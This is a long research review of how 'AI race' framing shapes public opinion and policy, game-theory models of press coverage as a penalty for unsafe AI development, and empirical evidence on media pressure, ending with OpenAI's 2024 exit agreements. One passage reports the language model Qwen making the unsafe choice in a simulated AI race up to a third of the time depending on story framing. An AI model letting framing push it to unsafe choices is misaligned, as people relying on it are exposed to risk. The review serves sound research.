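Members of the public are more confused about who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Only 12% said the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% said China was. Another 18% thought they were about equal, and a third were not sure. American models do better on most measures of performance, so the most common definite answer is probably wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind gives up safety it could have kept. But people who run AI companies may be less likely to make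 this mistake, because they can look up the test results.

News about Chinese progress might explain Pew's result, but the survey did not ask where people got their views. Those views may also matter less than companies suppose. Pew found that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 Change Research poll preferred stricter rules even if that meant ceding the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though opposition was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats or independents. In Change Research's March 2025 poll, most voters wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down.

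Respondents give up nothing by choosing safety in a poll, and some pollsters have clients with an interest in the answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey that a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned as part of its campaign on AI. Still, Change Research presented voters with the companies' own argument, and most rejected it.

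### What experiments have found

Randomly assigning people different articles can separate the effect of reading about a race from the opinions they already had, which polls cannot do. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, included such an experiment in a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment in detail.

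Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The war-risk article warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
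- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), which means many people did not see cooperation and military investment as alternatives.

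Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did not measurably increase support for it. If the war-risk result is sound, a story about an arms race can make people less eager for one, provided it explains the danger. But the common-humanity article, which gave almost the same warning, had no such effect. The war-risk result could be related to Musk, or it could be luck, since three articles and two questions allow six comparisons.

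A larger problem with the design is that everyone read the opening sentence about an arms race, so the experiment can compare the messages that followed but cannot show the effect of the race frame itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, cannot show that effect either, because no version of it mentioned a race. It asked people to choose between packages of AI rules, and they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

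*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave once they are in a race. Participants played in pairs in a game that lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the greater the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

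The researchers found no significant difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, though they had predicted more caution at 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8 in the fullest version of the analysis. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, though the paper's title mentions it first. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe in the next round, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest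 that being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

These findings support the idea that rivals respond in kind, but they are exploratory, and the players were not running AI companies. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a careless AI developer endangers other people. Finally, the players were in a real race, so the experiment doesn't show that people would behave the same way if they had only read that they were in one.

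Political events offer some evidence outside the laboratory, though cause and effect are hard to separate. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, before the coverage of R1 appeared, so that coverage could hardly have prompted him. Sacks later used the race story to justify the decision, saying R1 had proved it right because the order had held American companies back.

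The evidence that race talk damages cooperation is more direct. In 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for associating with Chinese officials after he called for international cooperation on AI regulation alongside two Chinese scientists. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American action plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's account, relayed to Transformer by the China specialist Samm Sacks, but it describes the effect that critics fear. Even so, Transformer also notes a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

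### What China says it wants

If China is not trying to reach AGI first, the United States is trying to beat a country that is not racing it. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's published plans give him some support. In 2017, its government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its current strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed to any particular approach.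 The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a single breakthrough.

The government's actions seem to fit what it has written. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which Transformer argues a serious state project to build AGI would require.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. The comparison favors its argument because Zhipu is small. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years. That is a large sum, though still far less than Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Chan, a China specialist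 at Brookings, told a House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered.

China's modest aims may also reflect a shortage of chips. According to IT Brief UK, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. A government whose companies cannot buy enough chips for a race to AGI has good reason to prefer a plan that needs fewer of them. If the shortage explains China's aims, China might race once it had the chips, and supporters of export controls could claim that the controls had prevented it from racing. Public documents can't settle this, since a state with a secret AGI project would be very unlikely to mention it in a Five-Year Plan.

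China's position may be changing as well. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They think China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. In that case, however, China would be responding to policy, and it would have to respond to chip controls even if no newspaper had called the contest a race.

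### The case for calling it a race

Even critics of the race framing accept that it is partly true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for scarce researchers and governments announced ambitious goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that American companies are racing each other to AGI. A newspaper that avoided the word "race" for fear of encouraging these companies would hide the main reason they might test their models too little, and voters would have less reason to demand rules.

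In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement and treats the race as a reason for alarm. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats it as a danger to manage, and argues that traditional arms control would suit AGI badly. If the race is dangerous, people need to hear about it before they can support measures to contain it.

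Governments can also compete dangerously without agreeing on a finish line. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack. Coverage that mentions only China's interest in AI for factories and elderly care would misinform American readers.

Some people go further and argue that the United States should race for the sake of safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that if the country had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to make AI safe. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is safer when it is further ahead. But the leader has to choose to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence must assume that it would give a decisive military advantage and that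 states act to survive. On those assumptions, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to start a war.

Defenders of the term "race" are right that companies are racing and that militaries are competing. Their case is weakest for a race between governments to AGI, because there is little evidence that China intends to race. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements in which experts from both countries warn that AI could escape human control. A reporter who mentions only the rivalry leaves out this shared fear, which gives the two countries something to negotiate about.

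### One chip decision, told two ways

The Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China shows how much depends on the telling. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes advanced chips as the newest weapons in a great power rivalry and technology as the battlefield. A news story written in that spirit might begin:

> Washington has handed Beijing a powerful weapon in the race for AI supremacy. America's lead is only a matter of months, and China will use Nvidia's H200 chips to close the gap.

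The same news without the frame might read:

The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese AI developers have struggled to get advanced chips. Nvidia, which has called export controls misguided, stands to gain new sales.

The first version leaves out Nvidia's interest in the decision and the conditions on the sales, and it presents China's intentions as fact. It also makes the lead look small and a Chinese victory frightening, both of which reduce safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Most importantly, it omits that the administration could call the sale a winning move. Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than having China learn to make its own, so by his definition of winning, the sale puts America further ahead.

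The second version leaves out why the United States restricted the chips. Readers could think the decision was only about trade and miss the possibility that the chips would help China's military or narrow the American lead. They also wouldn't learn that the policy is controversial among people who want America to win. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of a different chip, the H20, in 2025, Washington's national security experts were angry, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). A reporter could fix most of this by adding a sentence on what those experts fear and another on why Sacks disagrees, and by using the word "race" only when attributing it to someone who used it.

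## Bad publicity as a penalty for unsafe development

News about a rival can push a developer to hurry, but hurrying can also hurt the developer if the news reports its conduct and enough users, staff or investors leave as a result. This reputational penalty makes development safer only if the developer would lose more from it than from doing the safety work.

Two overlapping groups of researchers have worked out when that happens. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ask whether the press can keep products safe without any regulation. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, which a Royal Society journal published online in April 2026, Balabanova and colleagues add regulators, and commentators who investigate only if it benefits them. Both papers use assumed numbers because nobody has measured these quantities for real companies,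 so the exact thresholds matter less than what raises or lowers them.

### A game between developers and users

In the first model, a user meets a developer, who offers either a safe product or an unsafe one. Making the product safe costs the developer an extra c_c, and the developer earns b_c if the user adopts it. The user gains b_u from a safe product and loses a larger amount, c_u, from an unsafe one.

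The user cannot tell which kind of product it is, but can follow media that review developers. Good media investigate, and judge a developer correctly with probability q. Following good media costs the user c_i, because they pass on the cost of investigating in some way. Worthless media are free, but their recommendations are random.

These are the average payoffs:

| What the user does | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
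|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | −c_c | 0 |
| Adopts everything | b_u | −c_u | b_c − c_c | b_c |
| Follows worthless media | 0.5b_u | −0.5c_u | 0.5b_c − c_c | 0.5b_c |
| Follows good media | qb_u − c_i | −(1 − q)c_u − c_i | qb_c − c_c | (1 − q)b_c |

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better, so strategies that are more successful than average spread. The players act only in their own interest.

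Worthless media soon lose their followers. Following them brings a user half the gain or loss of adopting everything, so the user does better by adopting everything if that brings a gain and refusing everything if it brings a loss.

### How many readers a penalty needs

Three of the four kinds of user treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so they give a developer no reason to be safe. Only the followers of good media do. Suppose they make up a share x of all users. A safe developer wins a fraction q of them and an unsafe developer wins 1 − q, so being safe wins an extra 2q − 1. That is worth x(2q − 1)b_c to the developer, and safety pays if this exceeds its cost:

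x(2q − 1)b_c > c_c, or x > c_c / ((2q − 1)b_c).

In the paper's main example, a developer earns 0.4 from each adoption, safety costs 0.1 and good media are right 90% of the time. Safe development is then more profitable than unsafe development only if more than 0.1/(0.8 × 0.4), or about 31%, of users follow good media. If the media are right only 70% of the time, that threshold rises to 62.5%. If they are right 62.5% of the time or less, safe development isn't more profitable even when every user follows them.

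The media also need a larger audience when safety work is more expensive. If safety costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, media that are right 90% of the time need 62.5% of users to follow them, the same share that media that are right 70% of the time need when safety costs 0.1. Media that can get developers to fix an inexpensive fault may therefore have no effect on a fault that takes months to fix.

"Following" good media means acting on what they report. Someone who reads that a chatbot is unsafe and keeps using it counts as a user who adopts everything. But the required audience may be smaller than 31% suggests. If a developer earns most of its money from a few large business customers, their share of its revenue matters rather than their number, and a report that only their purchasing departments read could be enough.

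### Free-riding on good reporting

Good media are worth paying for only while there is a serious risk of adopting something unsafe. Suppose a share y of developers are safe. Adopting everything then earns a user

b_u y − c_u(1 − y),

and following good media earns

qb_u y − (1 − q)c_u(1 − y) − c_i.

The second amount is larger only if

y < (qc_u − c_i) / (qc_u + (1 − q)b_u).

Suppose a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and good media costs 0.1 and is 90% accurate. Once more than 0.62/0.76, or about 82%, of developers are safe, the user does better by adopting everything and saving the cost of good media. Such users are free-riding on the people who follow the reporting, who give developers a reason to behave well.

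If too many users do this, the share who follow good media falls below 31% and developers can profit from unsafe products again. More users then suffer harm, good media become worth paying for, and developers have to make safer products. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find these cycles in their equations and in simulations of 100 users and 50 developers.

The two thresholds also give the point around which the cycles turn, where 31% of users follow good media and 82% of developers are safe. At this balance point, no user or developer gains by changing strategy. About 18% of developers are still unsafe because, if fewer were, users would stop following good media. Making safety work cheaper would reduce the number of users who need to follow good media, but not the share of unsafe developers. Cheaper reporting would reduce that share, because users would keep paying for it even when fewer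 developers were unsafe. Halving its cost to 0.05 raises the share of safe developers at the balance point to 88%.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) examines a similar problem in a repeated game between users and developers. It defines trust as checking less, rather than as a single decision to adopt a product, and warns that incentives can lead AI companies to shift more and more risk onto their users. A company's good record may therefore become dangerous if it leads everyone to stop checking.

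### When the penalty never gets started

Good media always return in the cycles, but sometimes the game ends in a state with no safe products and no users. In that state, neither side gains by changing on its own. Users do best to refuse every product because all are unsafe, and a developer who made a safe one would pay for safety but sell nothing because every user refuses.

With the costs in the main example, users do better by refusing every product than by following good media when fewer than about 41% of developers are safe. Users must pay to follow good media, which will sometimes recommend an unsafe product. When too few products are safe, the benefit from the safe ones users find doesn't make up for these losses.

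Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their equations from 1,172,286 starting mixes of users and developers, and 38.6% ended in this trap. That share doesn't estimate how often the press would fail in reality, because the starting mixes were evenly spaced and some are much less plausible than others. But it does show that the starting mix matters. In one example where safety work cost more and good media cost less, the cycles continued if 50% of developers were safe at the start, but starting with 45% led to collapse.

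The trap isn't always permanent. In the simulations with limited numbers of players, users and developers occasionally tried a different strategy at random. Even when everyone started out unsafe or unwilling to adopt, enough of these random changes succeeded for safe products and good media to spread. An industry with a bad reputation might recover the same way if a few companies offered safer products and a few customers were willing to check them.

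The cooperation rate averaged 0.54 across all the starting mixes. This rate is the average of the share of developers who are safe and the share of users who adopt, so a market where all users adopt but no developers are safe would still score 0.5.

The paper also reports that cooperation breaks down when safety work costs more than about 0.25 or good media cost more than about 0.35. The limit for safety work is plausible, because it would be at most 0.32 even if all users followed media that were right 90% of the time, and the cycles never keep all users following them. The limit for good media looks too high. With the paper's other values, good media that cost more than about 0.21 are never a user's best choice, whatever share of developers are safe. Perhaps the average includes cooperation that was still dying out.

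### When commentators choose whether to investigate

In the first model, good media always investigate. Real reporters and commentators have their own reasons to investigate or not, and Balabanova and colleagues model this by letting the media choose.

A commentator who investigates pays c_I and always gives a correct recommendation. One who doesn't investigate guesses, and is wrong with probability p_w. If users follow the commentator, a correct recommendation brings a reputational gain of b_I and a wrong one a reputational loss of c_w. If a share y of users follow commentators (in the first model, y stood for safe developers), investigating earns

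yb_I − c_I,

while guessing earns

y((1 − p_w)b_I − p_w c_w).

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for investigating:

y p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

The paper uses p_w inconsistently. In its parameter list and payoff tables, as in this report, p_w is the chance that a guess is wrong, but in one passage it is the chance that a guess is right. This doesn't affect the paper's main examples, which set p_w to 0.5.

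Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, a commentator gains 1 from a correct recommendation and loses 1 from a mistake, and an investigation costs 0.5. If 60% of users follow commentators, investigating brings an extra 0.6, which is more than it costs. If the investigation costs 5, the commentator will guess, because investigating would bring only an extra 1 even if every user followed commentators.

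A commentator can therefore fail to investigate because too few people are listening, the work is too expensive or mistakes go unpunished. The decision also depends on how often a guess would be right. If guesses are wrong only 10% of the time, investigating in the first example brings an extra 0.12, and guessing is the better choice. The model keeps this error rate fixed, but in reality it would probably fall as developers became safer, since a commentator could praise every product and rarely be wrong. Safer conduct by developers may then weaken the motive to investigate as well as the motive to pay for investigations.

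Balabanova and colleagues find that honest reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong. They also find a trap like the one in the first model, where nobody investigates, adopts AI, builds safely or regulates properly. This trap is stable only if unsafe AI harms its users. If unsafe AI still benefits them somewhat, they have a reason to adopt it even on the advice of a commentator who is guessing.

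The researchers also had language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, as the mathematics predicted. But this is weak evidence about people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested the language model Qwen in a simplified AI race, changing the story around the race but keeping the payoffs the same. Qwen never made the unsafe choice when the story was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories.

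### Developers or their regulators

Balabanova and colleagues compare two jobs for the press. Commentators can investigate developers and tell users which products are safe, or investigate regulators and tell users whether anyone is enforcing the rules. In the second case, if the regulator enforces the rules, users adopt the product without knowing whether its developer is safe.

In the paper's main examples, a developer earns 4 from adoption, pays 0.5 for safety, and pays a fine of 1.5 if an effective regulator catches it selling an unsafe product. When commentators investigate honestly and users follow them, developers earn:

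| | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators, who are effective | Commentators investigate regulators, who are lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe developer | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Media investigations of developers give them a much stronger reason to be safe. Bad publicity causes an unsafe developer to lose all its sales, whereas under an effective regulator it keeps them and pays a fine. If the fine were less than the cost of safety, developers would pay it and remain unsafe.

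The two approaches have opposite effects on regulators. When the press exposes unsafe developers directly, nobody adopts their products, so regulators have no one to fine and stop spending money on enforcement. When the press investigates regulators, a lax regulator loses the income it receives from AI adoption, for example through taxes on sales. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, that income is worth 4, so regulators do their job unless enforcement costs more than that. Regulation broke down when the researchers raised its cost to 5.

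The result that favours investigating developers comes from a model without free-riding. Users in this model can follow commentators or refuse all AI, but they can't adopt everything without checking. If they could, developers might become unsafe again once people stopped checking, and by then regulators would have stopped enforcing the rules. This is a good reason for the press to keep watching regulators even when its reporting on developers is working.

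The model also assumes that both kinds of investigation cost the same. Checking whether a regulator carries out inspections may be much easier than finding out how a company tested an unreleased model. If so, commentators could find that they can only afford to report well on the regulator.

### Biased outlets and readers with many sources

Both models treat a bad source as one that guesses. Many real outlets are instead enthusiastic about AI or hostile to it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose extending the model so that an outlet assumes every developer is safe, or every developer is unsafe, unless it discovers the truth.

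Going by the first model's arithmetic, this kind of bias need not weaken the penalty. Suppose an investigation uncovers the truth 80% of the time. A trusting outlet then approves every safe developer and 20% of unsafe ones, while a hostile outlet approves 80% of safe developers and no unsafe ones. Either way, being safe raises a developer's chance of approval by 80 percentage points, the same as with unbiased media that are right 90% of the time. So the outlet still needs 31% of users to follow it.

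Bias does affect readers, because those who follow a trusting outlet adopt some unsafe products and those who follow a hostile one miss out on some good ones. In the main example, readers do better with the trusting outlet if more than two-thirds of developers are safe, and with the hostile outlet otherwise.

All this depends on the outlet publishing what it finds. Developers have no reason to improve if an outlet ignores the evidence and praises them all, condemns them all, or always praises one company and attacks its rival. Uncritical praise can also do harm. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite research linking over-optimistic coverage to greater adoption of unsafe products.

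Users in the model follow only one news source, but most people follow several, which can make the penalty stronger or weaker. Suppose a reader follows three outlets, each right 70% of the time, and believes whatever most of them report. If the outlets investigate independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and the share of users who must follow such sources falls from 62.5% to 44%. If all three repeat the same story, the share stays at 62.5%.

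A reader who adopts a product whenever any of the three sources approves it is easier to fool. Such a reader would adopt two-thirds of unsafe products, and 79% of users would need to follow the news in this way before safe development became the better strategy for developers. This reader has just as much information, but tends to believe the most reassuring report. Whether a wider choice of news helps depends on how people actually weigh conflicting sources, which Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave open.

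### Rivals who gain from a delay

In the first model, a developer who chooses safety loses only the cost of the safety work. In a race, the developer may also lose users to a rival that skipped this work. If that loss is r, the condition for safety becomes

x(2q − 1)b_c > c_c + r.

If r is 0.1, the same as the cost of safety, the share of users who must follow good media rises from 31% to 62.5%. If r is more than 0.22, no audience is large enough. Bad publicity is therefore least effective where the race is closest, which is also where developers take the most risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

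Competition can also strengthen the penalty. Users in the model either adopt the product or go without, but real users can switch. If bad publicity sends them to a safer rival, that rival gains the users the unsafe developer loses, so its safety work helps it compete. This works only if users can find a safer rival. If reporters expose one developer but miss an equally careless competitor, users may switch without becoming any safer, and the competitor profits from keeping its conduct quiet.

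The media can also reward developers for hurrying. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which the media choose headlines from leaderboard changes, safety incidents, regulatory action and company announcements. A developer that rushes out a model may get a bad headline for an incident, but also a good one for topping a leaderboard. The paper suggests shifting coverage towards incidents to see whether developers' investment follows, but leaves that test for later. If investment does follow, praise for fast releases could offset part of the penalty for unsafe ones.

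A small penalty may have almost no effect. In the evolutionary model that *Humans Are More Diverse* uses as a benchmark, developers choose the unsafe option 99.2% of the time when it carries a low risk for them, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. If bad publicity works like that risk, increasing it would change little until it crossed a threshold, after which developers would almost always choose the safe option. Real people may respond less sharply. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game showed no such drop in unsafe choices between medium and high risk.

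### Harm to people who are not users

Bad publicity is least effective against products that work well for their users but endanger everyone else. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues designed their model for harm to the user, such as wrong medical advice or leaked chatbot conversations. They say wider harms, such as biased decisions against minorities, would need a substantially different model.

Suppose we change one number, so that an unsafe product gives its user the same benefit as a safe one, 0.4, and harms only other people. A user who adopts everything then always earns 0.4, while one who follows good media earns at most 0.26, because they pay for the media and occasionally turn down a useful product. A selfish user would never follow good media, however accurate they were, so the developer would lose no users by being unsafe. Many catastrophic risks fit this description. For example,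 an AI system that could help someone build a biological weapon may be an excellent assistant to everyone else.

Balabanova and colleagues' more encouraging results don't solve this problem. In their main examples, an unsafe product still brings its user a benefit of 0.8. When commentators expose the developer, users turn the product down and get nothing, because the model assumes they heed the warning. Some real users might do the same on principle, but the model is of self-interested people, who would have no reason to refuse a product that benefits them.

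People other than users could still impose the penalty. The developer's condition requires that people with something the developer needs learn about its conduct and withhold enough to outweigh the cost of safety. *Why Talk to Journalists* points out that stories about OpenAI's GPT-4o and "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use) also reached policymakers and the company's investors and employees. A researcher may refuse to work on a dangerous system even if customers find it very useful. Investors are less dependable, because they may ignore harm to outsiders that doesn't cost them money.

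A regulator could also fine the developer, which would penalize it whether or not its customers object. For this to work, the fine must be larger than the cost of safety, and the regulator needs a reason to impose it. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, that reason comes from users who refuse to buy AI when the press reports lax enforcement. But users who are in no danger themselves would probably keep buying, so a regulator funded by AI sales would lose nothing by enforcing the rules poorly. The pressure would then have to come from voters, who can punish a government for lax enforcement even if they have never used the product.

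## What press exposure has changed in companies' conduct

Nobody has measured how much safety work AI companies do because they fear bad publicity, but economists have measured the effect of publicity in other industries, where there are thousands of workplaces to compare. Their results suggest that exposure can change conduct a great deal, and they help explain why it has changed some practices at AI companies and not others.

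### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 American states. In May 2009 it adopted a common rule for publicising the worst offenders. If an inspection led to fines above a cutoff ($40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others), OSHA would send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule to test whether other employers responded to the publicity.

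He compared workplaces with fines just above OSHA's cutoff for publicity to those with fines just below it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all publicised workplaces with the rest would have been misleading, because OSHA had chosen to publicise the worst. But a factory with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, except that it is more likely to appear in the local paper. Employers did not know about the cutoff, so they could not try to stay just below it.

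OSHA's offices did not apply the rule strictly. According to Johnson's 2017 draft, a fine above the cutoff made a press release only 26 percentage points more likely. After such a fine, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. By the draft's calculation, if publicity was the only thing that changed at the cutoff, each press release prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45/0.26). That is a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 at workplaces near employers with fines below the cutoff.

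Two checks suggest that the press releases, rather than something else that happened to employers at fines of $40,000, caused the improvement. Before 2009, only two of OSHA's regions used that cutoff for press releases, and nearby workplaces improved only in those two. Johnson also tried false cutoffs, where the chance of publicity did not change, and found no effect. The improvement lasted for the three years he followed, but only among workplaces in the same sector as the employer named in the press release.

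A fine above the cutoff also made serious accidents rarer. It led to 47% fewer inspections following a death or several hospitalisations, though this estimate is less certain because such accidents are rare.

The comparison between publicity and inspections is less certain. Johnson estimated in a draft that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to match one press release, but gave the number as 210 in the published paper. The 73% figure is the same in both versions, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper.

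Employers improved at least as much on faults that the press releases didn't mention as on those they did. If the releases had worked by reminding employers that OSHA was watching, employers would probably have concentrated on the faults mentioned. The improvement also appeared only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions if they have enough bargaining power to make refusal expensive.

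### Russian companies and American newspapers

OSHA's press releases carried the authority of a government agency, but in Russia between 1999 and 2002, much of the pressure came from an investor, the Hermitage Fund. It lobbied English-language newspapers to cover companies that violated good corporate governance, for example by cheating minority shareholders.

The worst abuses attract the most coverage, but they are also the most likely to provoke a reaction without it. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, separated the effect of coverage from that of severity by looking at which companies the Hermitage fund owned shares in at the start of the period. The fund had more reason to seek coverage of those companies, and its early holdings could not depend on how bad a later abuse was. The differences in coverage that came from those holdings can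 therefore be used to measure the effect of coverage.

"The Corporate Governance Role of the Media: Evidence from Russia" found that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the chance that a company would reverse an abuse by five percentage points. This estimate could be too high if Hermitage, an investment fund that held shares in the companies, also put pressure on them in other ways, such as by going to court. Luigi Zingales, who co-wrote the paper, adds in a summary of the research that coverage worked only when a company had broken a norm that most of society accepted.

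Newspaper closures offer another test of the press's effect on companies. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, examined 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities of listed American companies, including breaches of safety, environmental and employment law. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at affected facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to facilities that had not lost a newspaper. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the press may do more to prevent serious violations than to reduce the total number of violations.

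Heese and colleagues found that after a local newspaper closed, misconduct rose mainly at facilities of large or heavily covered companies, and not at less visible companies in the same county. A failing local economy could close a newspaper and also lead companies to cut corners, but it should have affected both kinds of company. The rise was also concentrated in counties that had only one local newspaper.

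The researchers then used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from local newspapers. Its arrival made closures more likely but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law. The closures that followed also led to more misconduct. The true effect may be larger than estimated, because the estimates count only violations that the authorities caught, and the authorities may have caught fewer without reporters' help.

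Press coverage does not always change companies' conduct. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Core and others which found that companies did not change executives' pay in response to it. Local newspapers also have reasons to be lenient with companies that buy their advertising and employ their readers.

### From thousands of workplaces to a few AI companies

None of these numbers applies directly to AI. A 73% fall in safety violations is meaningful because OSHA has standards and inspectors who count how often employers break them. A journalist who reports that a company tested a model too briefly usually has no inspector's finding to cite, and the company can dispute what "too briefly" means.

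Russian companies reversed abuses when the coverage showed that they had broken an accepted norm. Most people agree that a company should not take away pay that its staff have earned. People agree much less about how many weeks of testing a new model needs, or whether a company should stop training one when its competitors will not. Publicity is therefore likely to have more effect on ordinary misconduct at AI companies than on the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

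The evidence about unions is more encouraging. Few AI researchers belong to one, but their employers have reason to listen to them because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. But their interests differ from those of factory workers, who want a dangerous machine fixed for their own sake. An AI researcher may own shares that gain value if the company releases its next model quickly.

There are so few AI companies that a story about one is likely to reach all the others. This could make publicity more effective than it was among the workplaces OSHA oversees, but it makes the effect much harder to measure. Johnson could compare employers on either side of a cutoff, but no similar group of frontier developers missed the news about OpenAI. The closure of one outlet would not be a good test either, because many others cover the same companies.

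That leaves individual cases, and for each it helps to know what the public learned, what the company changed and how soon, whether the change lasted, and what other pressure the company was under.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also prohibited them from acknowledging that it existed, according to the Vox story as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. According to Gizmodo, that stake could be worth millions of dollars.

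OpenAI gave Vox a statement that people close to the company understood as a change of policy. When the reporter asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday 18 May, just over a day after the story appeared, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used the provision, that he had not known about it, and that the company was changing the wording.

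The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked OpenAI documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the exit agreements at a meeting the same day. On Thursday OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

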